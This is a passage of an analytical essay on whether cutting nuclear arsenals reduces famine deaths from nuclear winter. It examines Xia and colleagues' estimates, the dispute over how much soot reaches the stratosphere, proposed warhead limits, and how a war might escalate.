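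To estimate deaths, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. The last column below shows how many people would have no food at the end of the second year. Xia and colleagues expect all of them to starve.

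| Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (Tg) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

Cutting warheads from 4,400 to 500, or by 89 percent, reduces famine deaths by only 53 percent. A further cut to 250 halves the number of warheads but reduces the remaining deaths by only 17 percent. The threshold argument relies on deaths falling proportionally less than warheads.

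Although the rise in deaths slows as arsenals grow, warheads beyond the 500th still add many deaths on these figures. Cutting the number from 4,400 to 500 spares 2.8 billion people, or about 725,000 for each warhead removed. That is roughly two to three times the 250,000 to 370,000 people killed by each of the first hundred one-megaton warheads in estimates by McNamara and his staff.

At the lower end of the table, deaths rise faster than the number of warheads. With 15-kiloton weapons, a 60 percent cut from 250 warheads to 100 reduces famine deaths by 72 percent. Part of the difference comes from the scenarios, since the 100-warhead war takes place in 2008 and the 250-warhead war in 2025, when the cities are larger. But it also makes sense for deaths to rise faster than warheads at first, because the world grows more food than people need to survive. The first losses can come out of animal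 feed and waste, while later ones reduce what people eat.

At the upper end, famine deaths rise more slowly than warheads mainly because soot does. Between the last two rows, the number of warheads increases by a factor of 8.8, soot by 3.2 and famine deaths by 2.1. The shape of the curve there therefore depends more on the estimate of how much each city burns than on the climate and crop models.

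### Why the table is not a pure damage curve

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, the attackers hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The last two rows therefore differ in the countries attacked as well as the number of warheads, and no government could turn the last war into the one above it by retiring weapons.

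The table does not include a war among the larger powers fought with 500 warheads, but a rough lower limit on its soot can be calculated. If 4,400 warheads produce 150 Tg of soot, and the first 500 fall on the places with the most fuel, those 500 produce at least their proportional share, 17 Tg. That much soot would cause a famine similar to the one in the 16 Tg row, in which 926 million people starve. Cutting from 4,400 warheads to 500 would then prevent up to 83 percent of famine deaths instead of 53 percent.

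The size of the population limits the death toll in the last row. Xia and colleagues used data for 2010, when the countries they studied had 6.7 billion people, so 5.3 billion deaths is about 80 percent of that population. A war with twice as many warheads could starve at most another 1.4 billion. They also counted people killed directly among those who need food, so adding the two columns would count some people twice.

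Soot spreads around the world, but its effects are uneven. Under the same assumptions, the next table shows how the food available in the second year would change from its 2010 level.

| Country | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +25% | −56% | −89% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −41% | −82% | −100% |
| United States | +71% | −1% | −79% | −99% |
| India | −1% | 0% | −18% | −65% |
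| World | +14% | −6% | −37% | −77% |

The increases in the first column come from feeding people the grain that now goes to animals. Russia has lost most of its food by 16 Tg, so a larger war can reduce its harvests only a little further. India loses less than a fifth at 47 Tg but about two-thirds at 150 Tg. The largest wars add so many famine deaths because they extend hunger from the northern countries to the tropics. A cut from several thousand warheads to several hundred might save little of the food supply in the countries that made it, but much of the food supply in India and other countries near the equator.

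These results depend on one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single simulation for every case above 5 Tg. Xia and colleagues left out some things that would worsen the famine, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, damage from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination. They also left out changes that would reduce it, such as planting hardier crops or moving farms to warmer places.

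### Trade, rationing and resilient foods

The number of famine deaths depends on what people do as well as on the soot. Xia and colleagues calculated that without trade in food, the world's countries could have fed only 94.8 percent of their people in 2010, leaving out about 350 million even with normal harvests. This is more than the 255 million who starve in the smallest war, which produces 5 Tg of soot, when people eat half of the animals' grain. The world as a whole would then have more food for people than in 2010, so the estimated deaths in that war result mainly from assuming that trade stops.

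Xia and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the world shared its food evenly. The table compares those results with the deaths they expect without trade.

| Soot | What would feed everyone if the world shared its food | People without food if trade stops (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | No further change | 255 |
| 16 Tg | Halving household waste | 926 |
| 27 Tg | Ending household waste | 1,426 |
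| 47 Tg | Ending household waste and giving people all the crops now fed to livestock | 2,512 |

The same 47 Tg of soot could therefore starve 2.5 billion people or, in principle, nobody. At 150 Tg, these measures would not be enough. Even if people ate all the food that households now waste and half the grain now fed to animals, the world would have about 71 percent less food than in 2010. Without trade, ending household waste would lower deaths only from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion.

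Perfect food sharing would make the damage curve close to a step, with nobody starving after a war with 500 warheads and billions starving after one with 4,400. A climate threshold of the kind Carl Sagan proposed would then exist, but its position would depend on trade and rationing as much as on physics. Better preparation would let the world endure more warheads without famine, and a cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds would then save more lives.

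Countries are unlikely to share food perfectly after a nuclear war. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world had more than enough food. Russia and the United States, both major food exporters, would lose much of their harvest and could ban exports. Xia and colleagues expect countries in Africa and the Middle East to suffer severely as a result. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warns that even a limited war could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from the fighting.

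New sources of food that can be produced with little sunlight or warmth could help where sharing is not enough. These resilient foods include seaweed, mushrooms, protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen, and sugar that paper mills could make from wood. At the ration of 1,911 kilocalories, food equal to a tenth of the world's 2010 supply would feed about a billion people. In the 150 Tg war, that much resilient food would prevent almost a fifth of the famine deaths.

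Whether producers could reach that scale in time is uncertain. In Xia and colleagues' scenario, stored food would last about a year, and they thought it would be hard to make all the necessary changes before the second year. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term outcome depends crucially on how the food system adapts. It draws on research by ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters. It also calls for pilot-scale field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions, so the evidence that these methods would work is still thin.

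### The dispute over the soot

These death tolls all assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere. Scientists have argued about that since 1983, when Sagan, Toon and three colleagues published the first nuclear winter estimates. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Edward Teller, a physicist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, thought too much was uncertain to know how a war would change the climate, though he did not deny that cooling was possible.

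The current dispute began in 2018, when Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads of 15 kilotons. They modeled the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke in much more detail than earlier studies had. In their worst case the fires produced 3.69 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg usually assumed, but most of it stayed too low in the atmosphere to have much effect on the climate.

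The two groups arrived at similar amounts of soot from very different assumptions. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which the National Academies equate to 1,000 grams per kilogram of fuel, or 50 times Toon's figure. But they also assumed much less fuel, about 10 kilograms per square metre, reasoning that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete. So little fuel produces a weaker fire and a lower plume. The Academies calculate that with realistic soot production, the same simulations would have shown a climate effect too small to distinguish from natural variation.

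Robock and colleagues published a reply in 2019, and Reisner's group answered it. The National Academies cite this exchange when they explain why studies of the same war reach different conclusions about climate. One of the main reasons they give is that the studies differ on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere.

Later work suggests that each side may be right about a different kind of city. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore varied the amount of fuel in simulated fires. With about 160 kilograms per square metre, similar to wartime Hamburg, the fires sent smoke into the upper troposphere, where sunlight could lift it further, and the climate cooled. With 10 kilograms, the smoke stayed low, rain soon removed it, and there was no global effect. The dispute is therefore partly about how much fuel modern cities contain, which researchers could measure.

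Researchers also disagree about the effect of moisture. As damp air rises above a fire, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which can raise the plume by several kilometres. In 2022 Tarshish and Romps found that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere. They concluded that researchers should not use dry-air simulations, citing the 2018 Los Alamos study as an example. This weakens the main evidence for the sceptics. But the same moisture can form rain that washes soot out of the plume, and the National Academies call that process a major unknown.

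Other evidence suggests that the highest estimates are too high. Measurements from burning buildings give about 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel and forest fires about 0.5 grams, compared with Toon's figure of 20 grams. Burning oil gives about 39 to 53 grams, so a city with large fuel depots could produce more soot per kilogram than buildings alone. If the figure for buildings also applied to the 150 Tg war, its soot would fall to about 58 Tg. That is still more than in the 500-warhead war, which Xia and colleagues estimate would starve 2.5 billion people.

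The National Academies estimate that about 28 percent of the smoke particles from the Australian wildfires reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. This shows that large fires can send smoke that high, but the range is too wide to settle the dispute about smoke from burning cities. Soot made up only about 2.5 percent of the Australian smoke, and most of the rest was organic matter. Many models of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure soot, which absorbs more sunlight, rises higher and stays up longer.

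In models that start with the same 5 Tg of soot, the time for the amount to fall by about two-thirds ranges from 2 or 3 years to about 8. Organic matter, which most studies leave out, would also block light. Adding 15 Tg of it to 5 Tg of soot increased the loss of sunlight in the first year by about 20 percent in one study and 75 percent in another.

The National Academies defined four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended that several groups model these using the same inputs and compare the results. They did no modelling of their own and did not estimate deaths. They were most uncertain about the fires and their emissions, and about how societies would respond. They were more confident about the physical processes between these two stages. Enough soot in the stratosphere would certainly cool the planet, but the number of warheads needed to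 put it there is unknown.

Ross sees the dispute as a split between university scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in doubting it because nuclear winter would make a first strike self-defeating. That is a reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong. The Livermore study also fits the pattern poorly, since it found cooling when there was plenty of fuel.

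### Work in progress

The United Nations has begun its first assessment since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. In December 2024, the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to study the effects on climate, health, farming and economies, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted in favour, including China, while the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against. The panel has 21 members and will report in 2027.

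It may help to settle the scientific questions, but its co-deputy chair, Tomonaga, a doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, already hopes to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. That outcome is more extreme than the worst case in Xia and colleagues, in which more than a billion people still have food.

Recent research has extended the estimates to other causes of death. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the resulting skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. It finds thousands even after a war between India and Pakistan that produces 5 Tg of soot, though this is far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine. The study assumes soot amounts of 5 Tg and 150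 Tg, so it does not help resolve the dispute over how much soot a war would produce.

Toon, who has worked on the question since 1983, still finds deaths from the environmental effects hard to predict. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced a lecture he gave at Stanford University in October, describes deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to calculate, but suggests that the environmental effects could kill ten times as many people as the blast.

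### The damage curve if the sceptics are right

The sceptics could be partly or wholly right, and the two cases have different consequences for arms reduction. If they are partly right, only a fraction of the soot in Xia and colleagues' scenarios would reach the stratosphere. The table below estimates famine deaths in this case by interpolating linearly between the results for those scenarios and keeping the study's other assumptions.

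| Soot reaching the stratosphere | Deaths with 4,400 warheads (millions) | Deaths with 500 warheads (millions) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Xia and colleagues | 5,341 | 2,512 | 53% |
| A quarter as much | about 2,100 | about 670 | 68% |
| A tenth as much | about 870 | about 250 | 71% |

With less soot, fewer people die in either war, but the cut prevents a larger share of the deaths. The curve flattens only when the world is already close to starvation, and with less soot even 4,400 warheads don't bring it that close. Partial scepticism therefore weakens the threshold argument. The cut does save fewer lives, falling from 2.8 billion to about 1.4 billion and then to about 600 million, but even 600 million is more than the direct deaths in any war that Xia and colleagues studied.

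If the sceptics are right that no nuclear war would noticeably cool the climate, deaths would come from blast, fire and fallout, and from hunger and disease in the ruined countries. Xia and colleagues estimate 360 million direct deaths from a war with 4,400 warheads and 164 million from one with 500. This 54 percent reduction is almost the same as the reduction in famine deaths in their original estimates, but it spares about 200 million people instead of 2.8 billion.

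Even without any cooling, some people far from the war could starve if governments responded to it by halting food exports. The 350 million people whose own countries could not feed them in 2010 would be at risk whether the war involved 50 warheads or 5,000. Reducing arsenals would do little to protect them unless it also made war less likely.

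## Proposed limits on arsenals that would avoid a global famine

If a large enough nuclear war would starve much of the world, governments could try to keep arsenals too small for such a war. Since 1983, scientists and policy analysts have proposed limits ranging from 50 warheads for the whole world to about 2,000. The limits differ because their proponents disagree about how much soot a war would produce and how much harm is tolerable. None of the limits clearly marks a point at which deaths rise sharply.

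### Sagan's threshold

The best-known proposal comes from Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that drew policy conclusions from the original nuclear winter study. Sagan put the threshold for climatic catastrophe "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 of these warheads, which are designed to reach an enemy's homeland, so he called for a cut of more than 90 percent.

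The study behind the essay simulated several dozen wars. In one of the smallest, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons burned the centres of 100 cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. They carried only 0.8 percent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, yet average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere temporarily fell by roughly 10°C, about as much as in an ice age. Sagan inferred that smoke would have only minor effects until about 100 Tg entered the lower atmosphere at once, and that the effects would then worsen rapidly. A few hundred explosions over cities could produce that much smoke. An attack on missile silos would mostly raise dust, and reaching the threshold that way would take 2,000 to 3,000 powerful explosions at ground level.

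Sagan drew the threshold on a graph as a shaded band and warned that its edges were even less certain than they looked. He advised governments to assume a threshold below the band. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* gave a single "threshold" of 1,000.

Sagan wanted to limit arsenals, and not just governments' plans for using them, because if the whole world had fewer warheads than the threshold number, no computer fault, miscalculation or mad leader could cause a nuclear winter. Britain, France and China would have to join in, since their few hundred warheads, which hardly mattered beside 18,000, would matter a great deal beside 1,000.

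Sagan thought cuts could be useful even if they left arsenals above the threshold. He wrote that the further arsenals were above it, the more likely a major war was to cause the catastrophe, and he treated the former diplomat George Kennan's proposal to halve arsenals as a first step. The threshold argument uses Sagan's number but omits this part of his reasoning.

He also saw that the number could mislead. It applied only to warheads with roughly the yields of the time. Several thousand accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons, built to burrow underground before exploding, might not cause a nuclear winter, but they would be ideal for a first strike. Countries with small arsenals might also expand them to 500 or more warheads so that the great powers would take them seriously.

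The original study used a one-dimensional model, which tracks how smoke rises and falls but ignores its spread across the globe. Sagan estimated that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, which would still leave a catastrophe. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) thought an apocalyptic winter unlikely and predicted a ruinous "nuclear fall" instead, according to the American Institute of Physics' history *Wintry Doom* (2022).

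Their result weakens the case for a sharp threshold in the number of warheads that separates safety from disaster. If even a large war would bring a "nuclear autumn" rather than a nuclear winter, the harm would depend on how cold it gets, for how long and in which season. Cuts could still save many lives, because even a milder cooling could ruin harvests. According to the same history, much more advanced models have since predicted that a full-scale war would cause years of freezing summers and kill perhaps half of humanity.

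Sagan and Richard Turco, one of his co-authors on the original study, made the case for deep cuts at greater length in their 1990 book *A Path Where No Man Thought*. They still called for massive reductions in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* (1993), after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Harm to the attacker's own people

In his essay, Sagan also appealed to self-interest. He calculated that a first strike on the other superpower's land-based forces would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, near or above the threshold, so the attacker could destroy itself even if the enemy never fired back. Robock and Toon (2012) revived this argument in *Self-assured destruction*. They held that a war between Russia and the United States could cause a nuclear winter even after the cuts agreed in New START, and that treaties should take account of the climate as well as the number of warheads needed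 to destroy an enemy.

Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, derived their limit of 100 warheads per country from the harm an attacker would do to its own society. Most of their assumptions favour the attacker: every warhead hits its target, nobody retaliates and no fallout reaches the attacker's own country. Their main case is the United States, which is rich and has plenty of farmland.

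The study modeled attacks of three sizes. It estimated the soot from each by scaling down a simulation of a full-scale war, assuming that soot rises with the square root of the number of warheads because attackers would burn the densest places first.

| American warheads exploded abroad | Soot (Tg) | Expected starvation deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 140,000 |
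| 100 | 4 | 0 |

Going from 1,000 warheads to 7,000 multiplies the deaths by about 36, so a cut from 7,000 to 1,000 would prevent 97 percent of them. Deaths rise proportionally faster than the number of warheads because the United States has a large food surplus that small losses would not exhaust.

In the table, nobody in the United States starves at 100 warheads, and 140,000 people do at 1,000. Pearce and Denkenberger modeled nothing in between, so the table doesn't establish 100 as the right limit. They thought even the smallest attack would do unacceptable harm, because higher food prices would leave about 5 percent of Americans struggling to get enough to eat.

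They predicted much worse outcomes for most other nuclear-armed countries. If trade and modern industry collapsed and harvests fell by a tenth, about 70 percent of people in China and half of those in India and Pakistan would die. Most of those deaths come from the assumed collapse, since 60 percent of people in China and 40 percent in India and Pakistan would die even if harvests didn't fall. These figures are better evidence of how much these countries depend on industry than of how many warheads would be safe.

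Pearce and Denkenberger argue that 100 warheads would be enough to deter any country. Exploding them over China's 100 largest cities would kill at least 34 million people, by a deliberately low estimate. By one of their comparisons, about as many civilians died in the Second World War. But 34 million is only 2.5 percent of China's population, a tenth of the share of the Soviet population that McNamara wanted to threaten.

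The paper responds to several objections. Leaders may act irrationally, but no policy can protect against a nuclear-armed state willing to commit suicide. Attacks on remote military bases would produce less smoke than attacks on cities, but would also be less of a deterrent. An enemy might destroy some of the 100 warheads in a first strike, so the paper recommends putting them on submarines and aircraft, though it says the effect on stability needs more study.

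A limit of 100 warheads per country would also leave the nine nuclear-armed states with as many as 900 in total, which would produce about 12 Tg of soot by the square-root rule. Even the 4 Tg from a single country's 100 warheads is close to the 5 Tg at which Xia and colleagues expect 255 million people to starve if trade stops. The limit may protect the attacker's citizens without preventing a famine elsewhere.

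Limits for the whole world address this problem. According to Pearce and Denkenberger, Robock and Toon argued for 100 warheads worldwide, because a war between India and Pakistan with that many could make the world colder than it was in the Little Ice Age, a cool period that ended in the nineteenth century. That limit leaves no safety margin, since it would still allow a war of the size they warned about. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, halved it to 50 to allow for uncertainty. His limit was meant to prevent the permanent collapse of civilization, and he concluded that 50 warheads would be too few for deterrence. He suggested replacing nuclear weapons with biological ones, an idea that was widely criticized.

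### Asking governments to justify their arsenals

George Perkovich proposed a procedure instead of a fixed limit. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020), he argued that governments had spent decades asking how many weapons were enough to deter an enemy and should now ask how many were too many. Nuclear-armed states would describe wars they considered plausible, with low, medium and high numbers of warheads. Scientists would model the effects on climate and food, publish at least some of the results, and debate them in public.

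If the studies found little danger, governments would have better grounds for keeping their weapons, but if several found severe harm to countries outside the war, arsenals of that size would become harder to defend. Perkovich raised for debate whether the world would be better off if no country had more than about 300 relatively low-yield weapons. He also wanted governments to explain how their war plans comply with the laws of war.

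Franklin Miller, who worked on American nuclear policy for many years, objected to Perkovich that nobody has defined how many weapons, of what yields and on what targets, would cause a nuclear winter. He also argued that if the United States took the danger seriously, Russia could dare it to cause one, and American leaders would be deterred by their own weapons. The studies Perkovich wants would help to answer the first objection. The second is more serious, but refusing to study nuclear winter wouldn't remove the problem, because Russian leaders can read the published research too.

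Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency that maintains American warheads, believes that nuclear winter is real but told Perkovich that it didn't change his views on policy. He already knew that a nuclear war would be horrible, and he couldn't see how hunger in the Southern Hemisphere was relevant to deterring an enemy. If other officials think the same way, better estimates of famine may have little effect on the size of arsenals unless other countries press them to take famine into account.

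American practice is still far from what Perkovich proposed. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) report in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war cover blast and some fallout but leave out fires and climate, and that the main federal agencies offer no funding for research on the wider effects. They want Congress to require the missing calculations but don't propose a limit on arsenals.

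### Limits based on deterrence

Other proposals start from what a country needs to deter an attack. Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, has proposed 900 warheads for the United States as an intermediate goal. A group at Princeton University has proposed 650 deployed warheads, and the analyst James Acton has discussed cuts to 500.

| Proposal | Number of warheads | Whose warheads | Main concern |
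|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | 50 | The whole world's | Collapse of civilization |
| Robock and Toon | 100 | The whole world's | Cooling and famine |
| Sagan | Below 500–2,000 | The whole world's | Nuclear winter |
| Pearce and Denkenberger | 100 | Each country's | Harm to the attacker's own people |
| Princeton group | 650 deployed | The United States' | Deterrence |
| Global Zero | 900 | The United States' | Deterrence |

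A limit low enough to avoid a global famine may be too low for deterrence. If Russia matched Global Zero's figure for the United States, the two countries would have 1,800 warheads between them, near the top of Sagan's range and 18 times Robock and Toon's limit of 100 for the world. But if the nine nuclear-armed states shared 100 warheads equally, each would have about 11, and few governments would trust an arsenal that small to survive a first strike.

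Sagan thought an arsenal small enough to avoid a climate catastrophe could still deter an attack. American officials in the 1950s and 1960s had described arsenals of about a thousand warheads as an unmistakable deterrent, and he believed that far fewer would probably do. But his conclusion depends on his estimate of the climate threshold. It no longer holds if the safe number is 100 warheads, and if the sceptics about soot are right, there is no climatic limit on arsenals.

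Robock and Toon have also suggested a compromise, which Perkovich quotes. The United States and Russia would keep about 200 warheads each and stop aiming at cities and industrial areas. Their combined 400 warheads would exceed the limit Robock and Toon set for the whole world, so the proposal relies heavily on the change of targets. Sagan had doubted that anyone could verify such a promise, because a government could aim its missiles back at cities an hour after inspectors left.

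### How past cuts changed the worst case

The world has already cut its nuclear arsenals from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both gave the environmental danger as a reason for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Sagan hoped deep cuts would bring arsenals below his threshold by 2000, but they did not. The roughly 4,000 warheads deployed today are still twice the top of his threshold range.

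In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) examined the arsenals that a 2002 treaty allowed for 2012, up to 2,200 deployed warheads each for Russia and the United States. If both countries had destroyed all their other warheads, about 6 percent of the 1986 total would have remained. In the war they modeled, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each kill or injure 770 million people directly and produce 180 Tg of soot. They concluded that the aftermath would probably kill most of humanity, so the cut would not have reduced deaths by a similar proportion.

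Large cuts in warheads can leave the amount of smoke nearly unchanged, partly because attacks on nearby targets overlap. In the late 1980s, Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues modeled a Soviet attack on 3,030 American military and industrial targets with 500-kiloton weapons. So many of the targets were close together that the explosions covered only 348 separate areas, and retiring most of the warheads would have done little to reduce the smoke. Toon and colleagues calculated that this attack would produce about 21 Tg of soot. An attack on American cities with 1,000 well-spaced 100-kiloton warheads would produce 28 Tg, with a third as many warheads and a fifteenth of the explosive power.

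These comparisons probably understate what the cuts achieved. Bush and colleagues assumed that the attacker was not aiming at cities, and a Soviet planner who wanted to burn them could have produced more soot. The predicted effects of the same amount of soot have also become more severe. Scientists in the 1980s assumed that soot would largely clear in about a year, but in newer simulations it takes about five. The worst case may therefore look as bad as before, despite there being fewer warheads, partly because the models changed.

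A fairer comparison applies one method to both arsenals. If the number of warheads exploded in an all-out war has fallen in proportion to the world total, by a factor of 5.8, and soot rises with the square root of the number exploded, a war in 1986 would have produced 2.4 times as much soot as one today. On Xia and colleagues' figures, however, an all-out war today would still starve all but about 1.4 billion people, so the cuts could have spared at most that many.

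If only a tenth as much soot reached the stratosphere, the same method gives about 2 billion famine deaths for the 1986 arsenal and 870 million for today's, a fall of 57 percent. Both results use the same world population, so the difference comes only from the arsenals. The rule probably overstates the soot from the older war, because attackers would have run out of cities, of which fewer than 2,500 had more than 100,000 people in 1983. Even so, past cuts could have spared hundreds of millions of people in the worst case without bringing arsenals below any of the climate limits.

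### Whether any limit is a true threshold

Deaths would jump at a particular number of warheads if some step between the fires and the famine had a sharp threshold. Some steps may have one, since a firestorm needs a minimum amount of fuel and one hard frost can kill a crop. But a large war would burn many different cities, and the world grows many crops in many climates. These would reach their thresholds at different sizes of war, so the total harm would probably rise more smoothly than the damage to any one city or crop.

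The published estimates show no sudden rise in harm at any of the limits in the table. Robock and colleagues expect the effects on climate to increase with the amount of smoke. In Xia and colleagues' results, each additional teragram (Tg) of soot leaves roughly 43 to 65 million more people without food between 5 and 47 Tg, and about 27 million more between 47 and 150 Tg.

Soot also seems to rise smoothly with the number of warheads, so a cut wouldn't have to cross a threshold to reduce it. In calculations by Toon and colleagues, half the soot from a 2,000-warhead attack comes from the first 510 warheads if the target is China, the first 547 if it is Russia and the first 661 if it is the United States. The square-root rule predicts 500. Cutting an arsenal from 2,000 warheads to about 550 would therefore halve the soot.

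Robock seems to have reached a similar view, judging by the title of a 2013 article he wrote with Ira Helfand, "No such thing as a safe number of nukes".

Even if a sharp threshold exists, uncertainty about its position spreads the expected benefit of cuts across the range where it might lie. If Sagan's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, each warhead removed within that range lowers the chance of a nuclear winter by the same small amount.

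A limit on warheads is also much less certain than the soot estimate it is based on. If soot rises with the square root of the number of warheads, producing 10 times as much soot takes 100 times as many warheads. Two researchers who disagree by a factor of 10 about the soot from an attack will therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about how many warheads are safe.

Published estimates of the number of warheads needed to produce a given amount of soot differ by more than a factor of 20. Toon and colleagues calculate that a single American submarine with 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg of soot by burning Chinese cities. In Pearce and Denkenberger's model, producing that much soot would take more than 3,000 warheads.

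## How many warheads a war would use

The second premise of the threshold argument is that a war would use enough warheads to pass the saturation point both before and after a cut. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so the evidence comes from practical limits on how many warheads could explode, arguments about how leaders would behave, and forecasts.

### From stockpile to explosion

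A government can't fire all the warheads it owns. SIPRI estimates that about 5,700 of the world's stockpiled warheads are in central storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Nearly all of the warheads on high alert are Russian or American. A surprise attack could destroy many of the other deployed warheads at air bases or in port.

A first strike would not destroy every warhead, though. *Limited Nuclear War*, a 1970s Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, examined possible Soviet attacks on American nuclear forces and concluded that even the most comprehensive would leave the United States able to retaliate massively. Leaders would probably hold back some of the surviving warheads to deter further attacks.

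The invented example below combines these losses with failures and interceptions. Two states each have 4,000 warheads, 1,800 of them deployed. The state that fires second loses half of its deployed warheads before it can launch them. Each state holds back 30 percent of what it has left, 15 percent of the warheads it fires fail, and defences stop 5 percent of the rest.

| Warheads remaining | State that fires first | State that fires second |
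|---|---|---|
| In the stockpile | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Deployed | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| After the enemy's first strike | 1,800 | 900 |
| After some are held back | 1,260 | 630 |
| After failures | 1,071 | 536 |
| After interception | 1,017 | 509 |

Together the two states explode about 1,530 warheads, or 19 percent of their stockpiles. If the second state launches on warning, before the attack arrives, the total is about 2,030, or 25 percent. Retiring half of the deployed warheads would halve both totals, while scrapping all 4,400 warheads in storage would not change either one.

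In the largest war that Xia and colleagues model, 4,400 warheads hit cities, about 400 more than all nine nuclear-armed states combined have deployed. To fight such a war, governments would have to load warheads from storage beforehand and then lose very few. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies considered it "unlikely" that states would use up to 100 percent of their stockpiles, as some studies assume.

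### How a small war could become a large one

Within these limits, the size of a war depends on escalation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Such thresholds include the first nuclear explosion and an attack on the enemy's homeland.

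Leaders may deliberately escalate to make the enemy give way, raising the risk of a catastrophe that neither side wants. Jervis argued in 1984 that a state unwilling to fight an all-out war could still rationally take an action with, say, a 10 percent chance of causing one (quoted in Costlow 2023, *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?*). The risk accumulates if both sides keep doing this. Five such steps, if their risks are independent, carry a 41 percent chance of all-out war.

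Fear of losing one's weapons can have the same effect. A government that expects an attack on its missiles may decide to fire them first. The arms control advocate Herbert Scoville warned in 1975 that weapons designed to destroy the other side's forces put both sides under pressure to fire first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) adds that a country may try to protect a vulnerable arsenal in ways that lead to accidental or unauthorized war. For example, letting officers in the field decide when to fire makes an arsenal harder to disable but also harder to control.

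A war may also grow because leaders can no longer direct it. Carter (1985), a physicist who later became American defense secretary, pointed out that a drawn-out nuclear war demands more of command and communications than a single exchange does. Leaders who want to reply in proportion must know how much damage they have suffered, their forces must carry out the reply as intended, and the enemy must recognize it as proportionate. If any of this goes wrong, a strike meant as a signal to stop can look like the start of a larger attack. A false alarm can be just as dangerous, because it may lead leaders to launch what they think is retaliation.

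### The case that a war could stay limited

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn predicted that the first nuclear explosion in a war would probably frighten both sides into agreeing to a ceasefire almost at once.

Schelling argued that anyone who expected a small strike to lead to all-out war would have no reason to start small, because doing so would give the enemy time to choose how to reply. A small strike is therefore evidence that the attacker doesn't want a large war, and Schelling thought it should alert both governments to the need to stop. He also saw unused weapons as bargaining power. A state that fired everything in revenge would have nothing left to threaten with, so states have a strong reason to keep much of their arsenals unfired.

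Costlow, who used to work on nuclear policy at the Department of Defense, argues that the opposing view is inconsistent. People who believe that fear of escalation prevents nuclear war tend to assume that this fear stops working once a war begins. He argues that it could grow stronger, since the danger would be more obvious. He doesn't claim restraint is certain, because both governments would have to keep control of their forces, believe limits were possible, prefer a limited war to an unlimited one, and see signs that the enemy felt the same way.

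Public statements are a poor guide to whether leaders meet these conditions. The Soviet government insisted that even the smallest American nuclear strike would bring a massive response. After the Cold War, former officials said the threat was meant to strengthen deterrence, and that they didn't know how their leaders would have reacted.

Most of the strategists Costlow cites argue that a limited nuclear war is possible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. Harold Brown, the U.S. defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, was "highly skeptical" that anyone could control a limited nuclear exchange, but thought the government had a duty to prepare to try.

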